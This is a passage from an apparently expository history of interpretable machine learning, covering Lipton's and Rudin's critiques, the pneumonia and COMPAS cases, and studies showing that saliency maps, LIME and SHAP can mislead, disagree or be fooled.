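A single Newton step estimates the size better by using the Hessian of the data that remain after the removal. It is exact for least squares, and gives 1.25 in the example above. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proved that in a simplified logistic regression, the Newton step is much closer to retraining than the influence function is when the model has many more parameters than there are removed examples. But it needs a new Hessian for every group, so the computation grows with each group an auditor checks.

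These results are all for convex models. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* tested both summed scores and a correction for interactions within the group on a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST. The correction worked well for logistic regression, but for the network both methods underestimated the effects, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

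## 2015 to 2019: Disagreement over what "interpretable" means

Reading the coefficients of Koh and Liang's hospital model did not expose its fault, even though it was a logistic regression, which many researchers would call interpretable. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, had questioned that label in 2015 in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published in KDnuggets. He doubted that the usual distinction between interpretable logistic regression and black-box neural networks held for linear models with thousands or millions of inputs, which are common in fields such as genomics.

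### One linear model and four meanings

Lipton's example was a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of facts about a patient. If $w_j$ is the weight on the fact $x_j$ and $b$ is a constant, the predicted probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}.$$

A year later, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished four properties that researchers had all been calling "interpretability". The diabetes model has only some of them.

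Simulatability means that a person can work through a model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A doctor could work through a linear model with five inputs on paper in a minute. With 5,000 inputs, at five seconds per multiplication, the work would take about seven hours, and the doctor would finish without an overview of the calculation. Lipton therefore argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large one can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

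Decomposability means that each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. A weight may not show how an input relates to the outcome, because it depends on which other inputs the model includes. In a model that predicts diabetes, for example, the weight on sugar intake may shrink or even turn negative if the data also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, because training shifts weight onto glucose. Lipton gives flu vaccination as a similar example. Suppose a vaccine halves everybody's risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 4% to 2% for the young, and that 80 of 100 old people take it but only 20 of 100 young people do. Then 8.4% of vaccinated people get flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated. A model that leaves out age gives vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, while a model that includes age gives it a negative one.

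Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model with a penalty on large weights, one can prove that training ends at a single best solution, however many inputs the model has. Nobody can prove this for a deep neural network. Lipton noted that people outside machine learning seldom want this kind of transparency when they ask for an interpretable model.

Post-hoc explanation can be used on a model that has none of these properties. For the diabetes model, it could be a sentence naming the few inputs that contributed most to one patient's result. If thousands of inputs each contributed a little, that sentence may be true and still leave out most of the evidence.

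Developers can sometimes get a linear model to match a neural network by combining and transforming the inputs first. The linear model's weights then apply to quantities that mean nothing to a doctor. So developers may have to choose between a linear model whose inputs are hard to understand and a neural network that takes simple inputs but is itself hard to understand.

### Why people ask for it

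Researchers recommended interpretability as a way to gain trust, discover causes, predict how a model would do in new conditions, give people useful information or check for discrimination. Lipton saw that in each case, developers train and test a model for accuracy, but the people using it also care about something that the accuracy score doesn't measure. An employer, for instance, wants hiring decisions to be lawful and ethical as well as profitable, but cannot easily express legality and ethics as a number to maximise.

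The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) comes from an imaginary developer's complaint that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without a reason. Few researchers who made such claims had asked doctors what they would accept. Lipton also showed that whether a model counts as interpretable depends heavily on the definition. A linear model is interpretable if the word means simple, and perhaps if it means that someone can put the model's reasons into words. It is not interpretable if the word means that the model shows how the outcome comes about in the world. For a human decision-maker, the answers are nearly the opposite.

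One of the aims concerns accountability. Proposed European rules suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton reasoned that a useful explanation would then have to make claims people could disprove, and that there would have to be a way to change the decision if they did. Hardly any published work on interpretability dealt with this.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to say when people need an explanation. People accept machines that sort mail by postal code without one, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown how well the system works. The need arises when the problem is incompletely specified, which is different from being uncertain. A lender unsure whether an applicant will default can put a probability on it, but a lender who wants a fair model can't list every form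 of unfairness in advance. An explanation may then reveal something the lender forgot to rule out. If the lender can state the requirement exactly, such as equal error rates for men and women, it can test for it directly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked how anyone would know whether an explanation worked, and described three levels of testing:

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the diabetes model |
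|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Do doctors catch more wrong diagnoses with the explanation? |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople doing a simpler task | Can people predict the model's output from the explanation? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How many weights are not zero? |

Counting weights is easy, but cutting 5,000 weights to 20 doesn't show that doctors find more mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim would use such measures only after experiments with people had shown that the measures matter. They also wanted researchers to compare a method's explanations with ones written by people. An application-grounded test with refused borrowers would measure how many errors they found or how many appeals they won.

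No definition won general acceptance. In *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues proposed judging an interpretation by the model's predictive accuracy, how accurately the interpretation describes the model, and how relevant it is to a particular audience. In a 2020 survey with the same main title, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl still listed the lack of an accepted rigorous definition among the field's challenges. In an interview for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Lipton called interpretability perhaps one of the most confused topics in machine learning and said its economic role was often "to placate a consumer".

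### How people explain things to one another

Most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Psychologists and philosophers had studied the matter for decades, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 of their publications. People select one or two causes from many, and their biases affect the selection. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. They explain in conversation, taking account of what the other person already believes. They also ask contrastive questions, which *Explainable AI* (2017) gives in the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected.

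Contrast makes even a very large linear model easier to explain. Suppose Aisha asks why the bank refused her a mortgage and approved her neighbour. Before the conversion to a probability, the difference between their scores is

$$\sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x'_j),$$

where $x$ holds her details and $x'$ the neighbour's. Every input on which the two agree drops out. If they differ on ten inputs out of 5,000, ten products account for the whole difference, and the bank can state them exactly. The answer depends on whom Aisha compares herself with.

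Mittelstadt and colleagues used these findings to criticise methods such as LIME, which approximate a complex model with a simple one. Their example was an insect with six legs and four wings, which an observer takes for a bee. The observer will suppose that the bee has lost a wing if told that it has three, but may decide that it is a fly if told that it has two. A linear approximation gives the number of wings a single weight, so it can't represent both reactions. Making the approximation simpler reduces either its accuracy or the range of cases it covers.

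Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred contrastive explanations that people can question, partly because a computer can calculate them exactly. But they warned that whoever selects the explanation can use it to discourage a complaint. Kenji's employer, for example, could mention experience instead of race. They wanted explanations to help people argue about whether a decision was justified, and they wanted companies to keep the records people would need to do so.

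### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposed training interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. On this view, nobody can trust an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, because nobody knows which cases belong to the other 10%. That goes too far, because the bank can run both the explanation model and the black box on Aisha's application and see whether they agree. The harder problem is that the two models can give the same output while relying on different inputs.

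Explanations can also be too incomplete to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin would call the output of most such methods "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. Bordt and colleagues later took a similar position.

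The argument would have little practical force if interpretable models were much less accurate, but Rudin says they usually are not when the data are tables of meaningful facts. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed accuracy falling as explainability rises, but its axes had no scale and it was not based on data. In Rudin's own work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains.

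Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. If very many different models predict about equally well, as Breiman had found, then some of them are probably simple. This makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and somebody still has to find it. For a list of rules, Rudin's search minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of misclassified cases}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

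With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program CORELS adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them.

Finally, Rudin argues that black boxes persist partly because they are profitable. A company that charges for each prediction can't charge much for three rules that a judge could memorise, and it doesn't suffer if a wrong score keeps someone in prison. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even this would help a regulator question what the extra complexity had gained.

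### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that a rule-learning program found a lower risk of dying among patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk of dying. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

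Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

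An interpretable model therefore did not prevent the error, and someone with medical knowledge still had to recognise it. Whether it was an error also depends on what the model is used for. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said the uncorrected model was right for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatment.

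Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data in 2015 with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ can take any shape that fits the data, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk. They also showed chest pain and chronic lung disease lowering it, which the original study had missed. The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not.

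| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

These results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, although the readable model had to be more flexible than a plain logistic regression. On another pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the hospital researchers may have given up meaningful accuracy by choosing a model they could read.

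The readmission model, which uses 3,956 facts about each patient and has 4,456 terms, is a real example of Lipton's problem. Caruana and colleagues describe its predictions as fully understandable, but they show only the six largest terms for each of three patients. For one patient, the model put the chance of readmission at 93%, against an average of 9%. That is a rise of about 4.95 in log-odds, the scale on which the terms add up, and the six terms account for 1.49 of it, or 30%. Four of the six count the patient's hospital stays over different periods, so they largely repeat one another. A doctor can read any single curve, but the explanation of a prediction covers only part of what the model used, as it would for a black box.

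### COMPAS

The arrest-risk score COMPAS became the best-known black box in this debate. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against black defendants. In Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had rated black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica also fitted a regression in which race still affected the score after allowing for age and criminal history.

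The maker, Northpointe, rejected the charge under a different definition of fairness, by which a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. Both sides can be right. Suppose that 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do, whatever their race. If half of one group has high scores, a third of its members who do not reoffend will have been rated high. If a fifth of another group has high scores, that share is a ninth. A score then means the same risk in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high in the first group.

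Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticized ProPublica's regression, which assumed that the score changes linearly with age, as Northpointe's documents indicated. They tested this assumption using the lowest score at each age, mostly among people with no criminal record, and found that it fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50. After they removed the effect of age, adding race barely improved predictions of the rest of the score. In their best-fitting model, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506.

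Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly beyond age and criminal history, but they could not confirm this because they had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use. Northpointe could have settled that part of the dispute by publishing the formula, though this would have left open which definition of fairness a court should use. Rudin and colleagues found that a score based on age alone would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

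The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of the COMPAS formula in *State v. Loomis*, also in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had denied him due process by considering a score whose formula he could not examine. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the tool's limits. It reasoned in part that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score.

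The case of Glenn Rodríguez shows why that may not be enough. After a parole board turned him down, he found that one of the inputs on his COMPAS form was wrong. He could not get the decision changed, because without the formula he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

The alternative that CORELS found for Broward County predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, its rates of correct predictions and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS. A prisoner could see at once whether a mistake in his record changed the prediction. A 19-year-old man with no record could see that the model predicts his arrest only because of his age and sex, and could object to that in court.

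COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. A short list of rules that matches COMPAS's accuracy may still be less accurate than the best machine learning models. To compare simple models with complex ones, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which both did about equally well.

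### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO invited researchers to explain models of loan default. According to Rudin, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, instead entered an interpretable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The model sorts 23 facts about an applicant into ten groups, computes a risk for each group from a table of points, and combines the ten risks. Over five random splits of the data, it was about as accurate as the usual machine-learning methods, and FICO gave the entry a Recognition Prize.

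The result agrees with what Bruce Hoadley, who worked for FICO, had told Breiman about scorecards in 2001. It covers only one dataset, whose inputs FICO had already prepared in a meaningful form, but credit decisions usually rest on such data. Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to publish such a model, and thought they had perhaps served FICO's customers better than FICO had.

Applicants would still need a summary. For one person with a 95.2% risk of default, Chen and colleagues list the four most important factors. Two of them are that the average age of the person's accounts is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less, but the first implies the second. Another input is called "external risk estimate". If, as the name suggests, it comes from another company's model, explaining it to an applicant would require explaining a second black-box model.

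Chen and colleagues also offered explanations that hold without exception in the data. In one, the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people who have an external risk estimate below 63 and use more than 73% of their revolving credit. A lender giving an ordinary explanation might cite "too many accounts" even though it approved somebody else with just as many. A single counterexample would refute the stricter kind of explanation, as Lipton had asked, but only someone with access to the other applicants' records can look for one.

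### Images, cost and combining the two

Rudin's argument is easiest to make for tabular data. A single pixel in a photograph means little by itself, so a short list of pixels would not explain how the photograph was classified. For images, Rudin points to networks that learn typical parts of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and classify a new picture by how closely its parts resemble them. The networks base their predictions on these comparisons, and they were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But the measure of resemblance is also learned, so a viewer can see that the network matched two throats without knowing what made them count as similar. The gap between interpretable and black-box models is much wider for language, because nobody has written a rule list or scorecard that can do what a large language model does.

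Interpretable models also take more work to build. Rudin grants that the search for one can be very hard, that it requires knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. One medical collaborator spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. Rudin argues that the expense of an analyst's time is smaller than the harm from a flawed decision about somebody's freedom or health. That is persuasive for society as a whole, but the developer pays for the analyst while the defendant or patient suffers most of the harm from a flaw. The developer therefore has little reason to make the effort unless someone requires it.

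Some writers on medicine would accept a black box if it is more accurate. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports two of their arguments. The first is that doctors already use treatments whose workings they do not understand, such as electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. The second is that patients lose if a hospital gives up accuracy for a readable model. The second argument assumes that the readable model is less accurate, and the pneumonia results suggest that a hospital should test that assumption on its own data. In a citizens' jury study, participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than elsewhere.

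The two approaches can also help each other. The pneumonia researchers learned what their neural networks might be doing wrong by training a rule learner on the same data. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out how accurate a model could be. In another hospital study, a network reading chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Such an explanation can help a developer even if it is sometimes wrong, because the developer can test a suspicion with an experiment. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for interpretations used to judge a model, requiring their claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

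## 2018 to 2026: Tests of explanation tools and the case for treating them as statistics

Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, but did not show how often the popular tools fail or in what way. Between 2018 and 2022, three groups of researchers ran experiments to find out. Others then proved that some failures follow from the mathematics, so better software would not remove them. A group at the University of Tübingen concluded that these explanations are best understood as statistics. On this view, they summarise a model much as an average summarises a dataset, and people can misread them in similar ways.

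### Heatmaps of a network with random parameters

The heatmaps called saliency maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, the image-recognition network that Koh and Liang had used, and replaced its trained parameters with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the image. They computed the maps again after each stage, because a map that reflects what the network learned should change once the learned parameters are gone.

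| Map | How it works | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the output changes with each pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last layer that still keeps track of position in the image | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Stays almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map | Stays almost the same |
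| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but with scrambled signs |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but with scrambled signs |

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of those labels. These networks had memorised the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed a good deal, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the right diagnosis.

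Some saliency maps mislead because they multiply the gradient by the input. In an image of a handwritten 0, most pixels are black and have the value zero. Zero times any gradient is zero, so the map shows the shape of the digit whatever the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A viewer who expects the network to rely on a bird in a photo will take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

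Failing the test is strong evidence against using a map to find faults in a network, but passing is only weak evidence in favour, since a map can change with every parameter and still mislead. The result also depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

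### Biased models with harmless explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked whether someone could hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP, the two best-known feature attribution tools. They built classifiers that decided by race or sex alone, disguised them, and ran both tools on the disguised versions. The table gives the share of test cases in which a harmless input ranked first in the explanation.

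| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% |

The versions designed to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones. SHAP was harder to fool. The versions designed to fool it matched the biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases, so hiding the bias meant giving up some of it. Both tools estimate which inputs matter by running the model on artificial cases, and its outputs for those cases can differ from its decisions about real people.

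These models would fool only an auditor who looked at explanations instead of outcomes, however. The COMPAS classifier rated every African American defendant, and nobody else, as high risk, so counting its decisions by race would expose it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that an audit based on post-hoc explanations cannot certify a model as fair. It recommends interpretable models or audits that inspect the parameters directly.

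### When the tools disagree

The third test involved no attempt to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several tools to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the tools disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

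Nearly all of the data scientists thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different tools. They looked at which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. If $\mathrm{top}_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ most important inputs in explanation $E$, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

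Suppose LIME's top three inputs for Aisha are debt, income and age, in that order, and SHAP's are debt, previous default and income. The lists share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same place in both lists, so rank agreement, a stricter measure, is 1/3.

Krishna and colleagues compared six tools on four datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Agreement on images depended on whether the tools scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 over regions of a photograph. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001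 over single pixels.

Some of this disagreement occurs even when both methods are correct. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for each year in a job and falls by 0.5 points for each £1,000 of debt, and an applicant has one year in the job and £40,000 of debt. The gradient ranks the job first because 2 is larger than 0.5. Gradient × input ranks debt first because debt took off 20 points and the job added only 2. Both results are called "importance", but they measure different things. In the experiments, the gradient consistently disagreed with gradient × input and consistently agreed with SmoothGrad.

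Some of it is error, though. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to an interpretable model whose true ranking of inputs was known. Kernel SHAP put about 86% of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples and about 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% however many samples it used, and only about six of its ten strongest inputs were in the true top ten. Explanations also vary with the choice of model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) trained several equally accurate models on simple linear data and found that SHAP ranked the inputs differently across them.

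To study how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was shown, but gradient × input only 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is a poor way to find faults, because an explanation that exposes a surprising fault is the least likely to match it.

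The paper's introduction reports that in 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanations or didn't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had a personal rule, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are.

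*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more often. Data scientists would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two tools can agree and both be wrong. The approach also does not help an applicant who receives only one explanation and cannot know that another tool would have given a different one.

### The same SHAP value for rising and falling scores

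Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive SHAP value for an applicant's income doesn't imply that earning more would help. One of them was Pang Wei Koh, who had brought influence functions to neural networks.

The proof is short for a model with a single input. SHAP values have to add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, so if income is the only input, its SHAP value is that whole gap. Suppose equal numbers of people earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, and we compare three models.

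| Income | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| £30,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| £40,000 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Average score | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP value at £30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Somebody earning £30,000 gets a score of 50 and a SHAP value of zero from all three. A £10,000 raise would add 30 points, subtract 30 or leave the score unchanged, depending on the model.

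The theorem treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the attribution and has to say whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Call the chance of being right about a rising model the specificity and the chance of being right about a falling model the sensitivity, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. A user who ignores the explanation and says "falling" with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user of SHAP can't be sure of doing better:

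$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

In the table, the rising and falling models have the same SHAP value, so a user who relies on that value is equally likely to say "falling" for either one.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the gap from the average. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. It does not cover the plain gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour very close to the applicant's inputs. The gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change, but it may be wrong about a raise of £10,000.

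This is a worst case, and training might produce only models on which SHAP works well. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

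People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. One study of cancer trials took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. Of the three models in the table, only the flat one fits that reading.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model on altered inputs to find out. Suppose a model's output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of an input, and an auditor wants to know whether it ever changes by $\varepsilon$ or more while the input stays within $\delta$ of its present value. If the auditor tries $n$ random values in that range, the chance of noticing such a change is at least

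$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five tries give a 92% chance. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together, and ten inputs need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. An auditor with access to the model can do that many runs, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank cannot run the model at all.

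*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues found, because a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make attribution fail even for very simple functions. It proposes giving one score to the whole group instead of one to each input.

### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether an attribution could answer a particular question. In a paper revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues use a less demanding test. They ask whether the recipient of an explanation can learn anything about the model's other predictions that they could not have worked out from the explained prediction alone.

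Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the recipient considers possible, $f$ the real one, $x_0$ the applicant and $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ the explanation. The prediction narrows the possibilities, and the explanation may narrow them further:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}.$$

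Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other people. Write $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S$ for all the lists of $n$ predictions that the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ can produce for them, and likewise for $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S.$$

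In other words, at least one list of predictions for other people was possible before the explanation arrived and is impossible afterwards.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A recipient who learns that the gradient at £30,000 is zero can rule out trees with a threshold at exactly £30,000. But a tree with its threshold a penny higher can make the same predictions for everyone in the sample, so the recipient has learned nothing about how the model treats other people.

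Two functions show how a true gradient can mislead. Let $x$ be income in thousands of pounds and consider the scores

$$f(x) = 50 + 2(x-30),$$

$$g(x) = 50 - 2(x-30) + 0.04\,\sin\!\big(100(x-30)\big).$$

At an income of £30,000, both functions give a score of 50 and have a gradient of 2 (for $g$, $-2 + 0.04 \times 100 = 2$). Either model's owner could truthfully tell an applicant that the score rises by 2 points per extra £1,000. But at £40,000, $f$ gives 70 and $g$ gives about 30, because $g$ is a falling line with a tiny ripple, and its score rises for only about the first £10 of extra income.

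If the applicant knows that the model is a straight line, the prediction and the gradient determine the model completely, so the explanation is highly informative. If the model could have ripples, the explanation is uninformative by this definition, because any model with the right prediction for the applicant can be given the reported gradient there without changing its predictions for any finite list of other people. The model only has to bend in a region around the applicant too small to contain any of them.

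Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors. An anchor is a rule describing cases that almost always get the same decision, such as "the bank refuses 95% of people with an income below £30,000 and a previous default". The 95% is the anchor's precision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
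|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is limited in size and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 100% | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
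| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A perfect anchor and a nearest counterfactual are informative even for very complex models because each establishes the model's decision throughout a region. If the nearest approved application has an income of £45,000, the model cannot approve an otherwise identical one at £40,000. Practical search methods do not guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual, so the applicant learns the decision at only one point.

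SHAP fails partly because it depends on cases that never occur. Suppose everyone with a high income owns a home and no one else does. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only home ownership can then make the same decision about every real person. Yet the common version of SHAP attributes the first model's decisions entirely to income and the second's entirely to home ownership. Two models can also make different decisions and have the same SHAP values. Slack and colleagues exploited SHAP's dependence on cases that never occur.

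If one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative. This is a problem for companies that average SHAP values over thousands of customers to describe a model as a whole. The results hold even when the lender is honest and the explanations are computed without sampling error.

But the definition is strict, because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision fails the test, since any given person who satisfies the rule might be in the other 5%. Yet someone picked at random from those who satisfy it has a 95% chance of refusal, and most people would call that information. An error rate measured for a whole population would fail in the same way. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work, so for now an explanation that is "uninformative" by their definition may still be useful.

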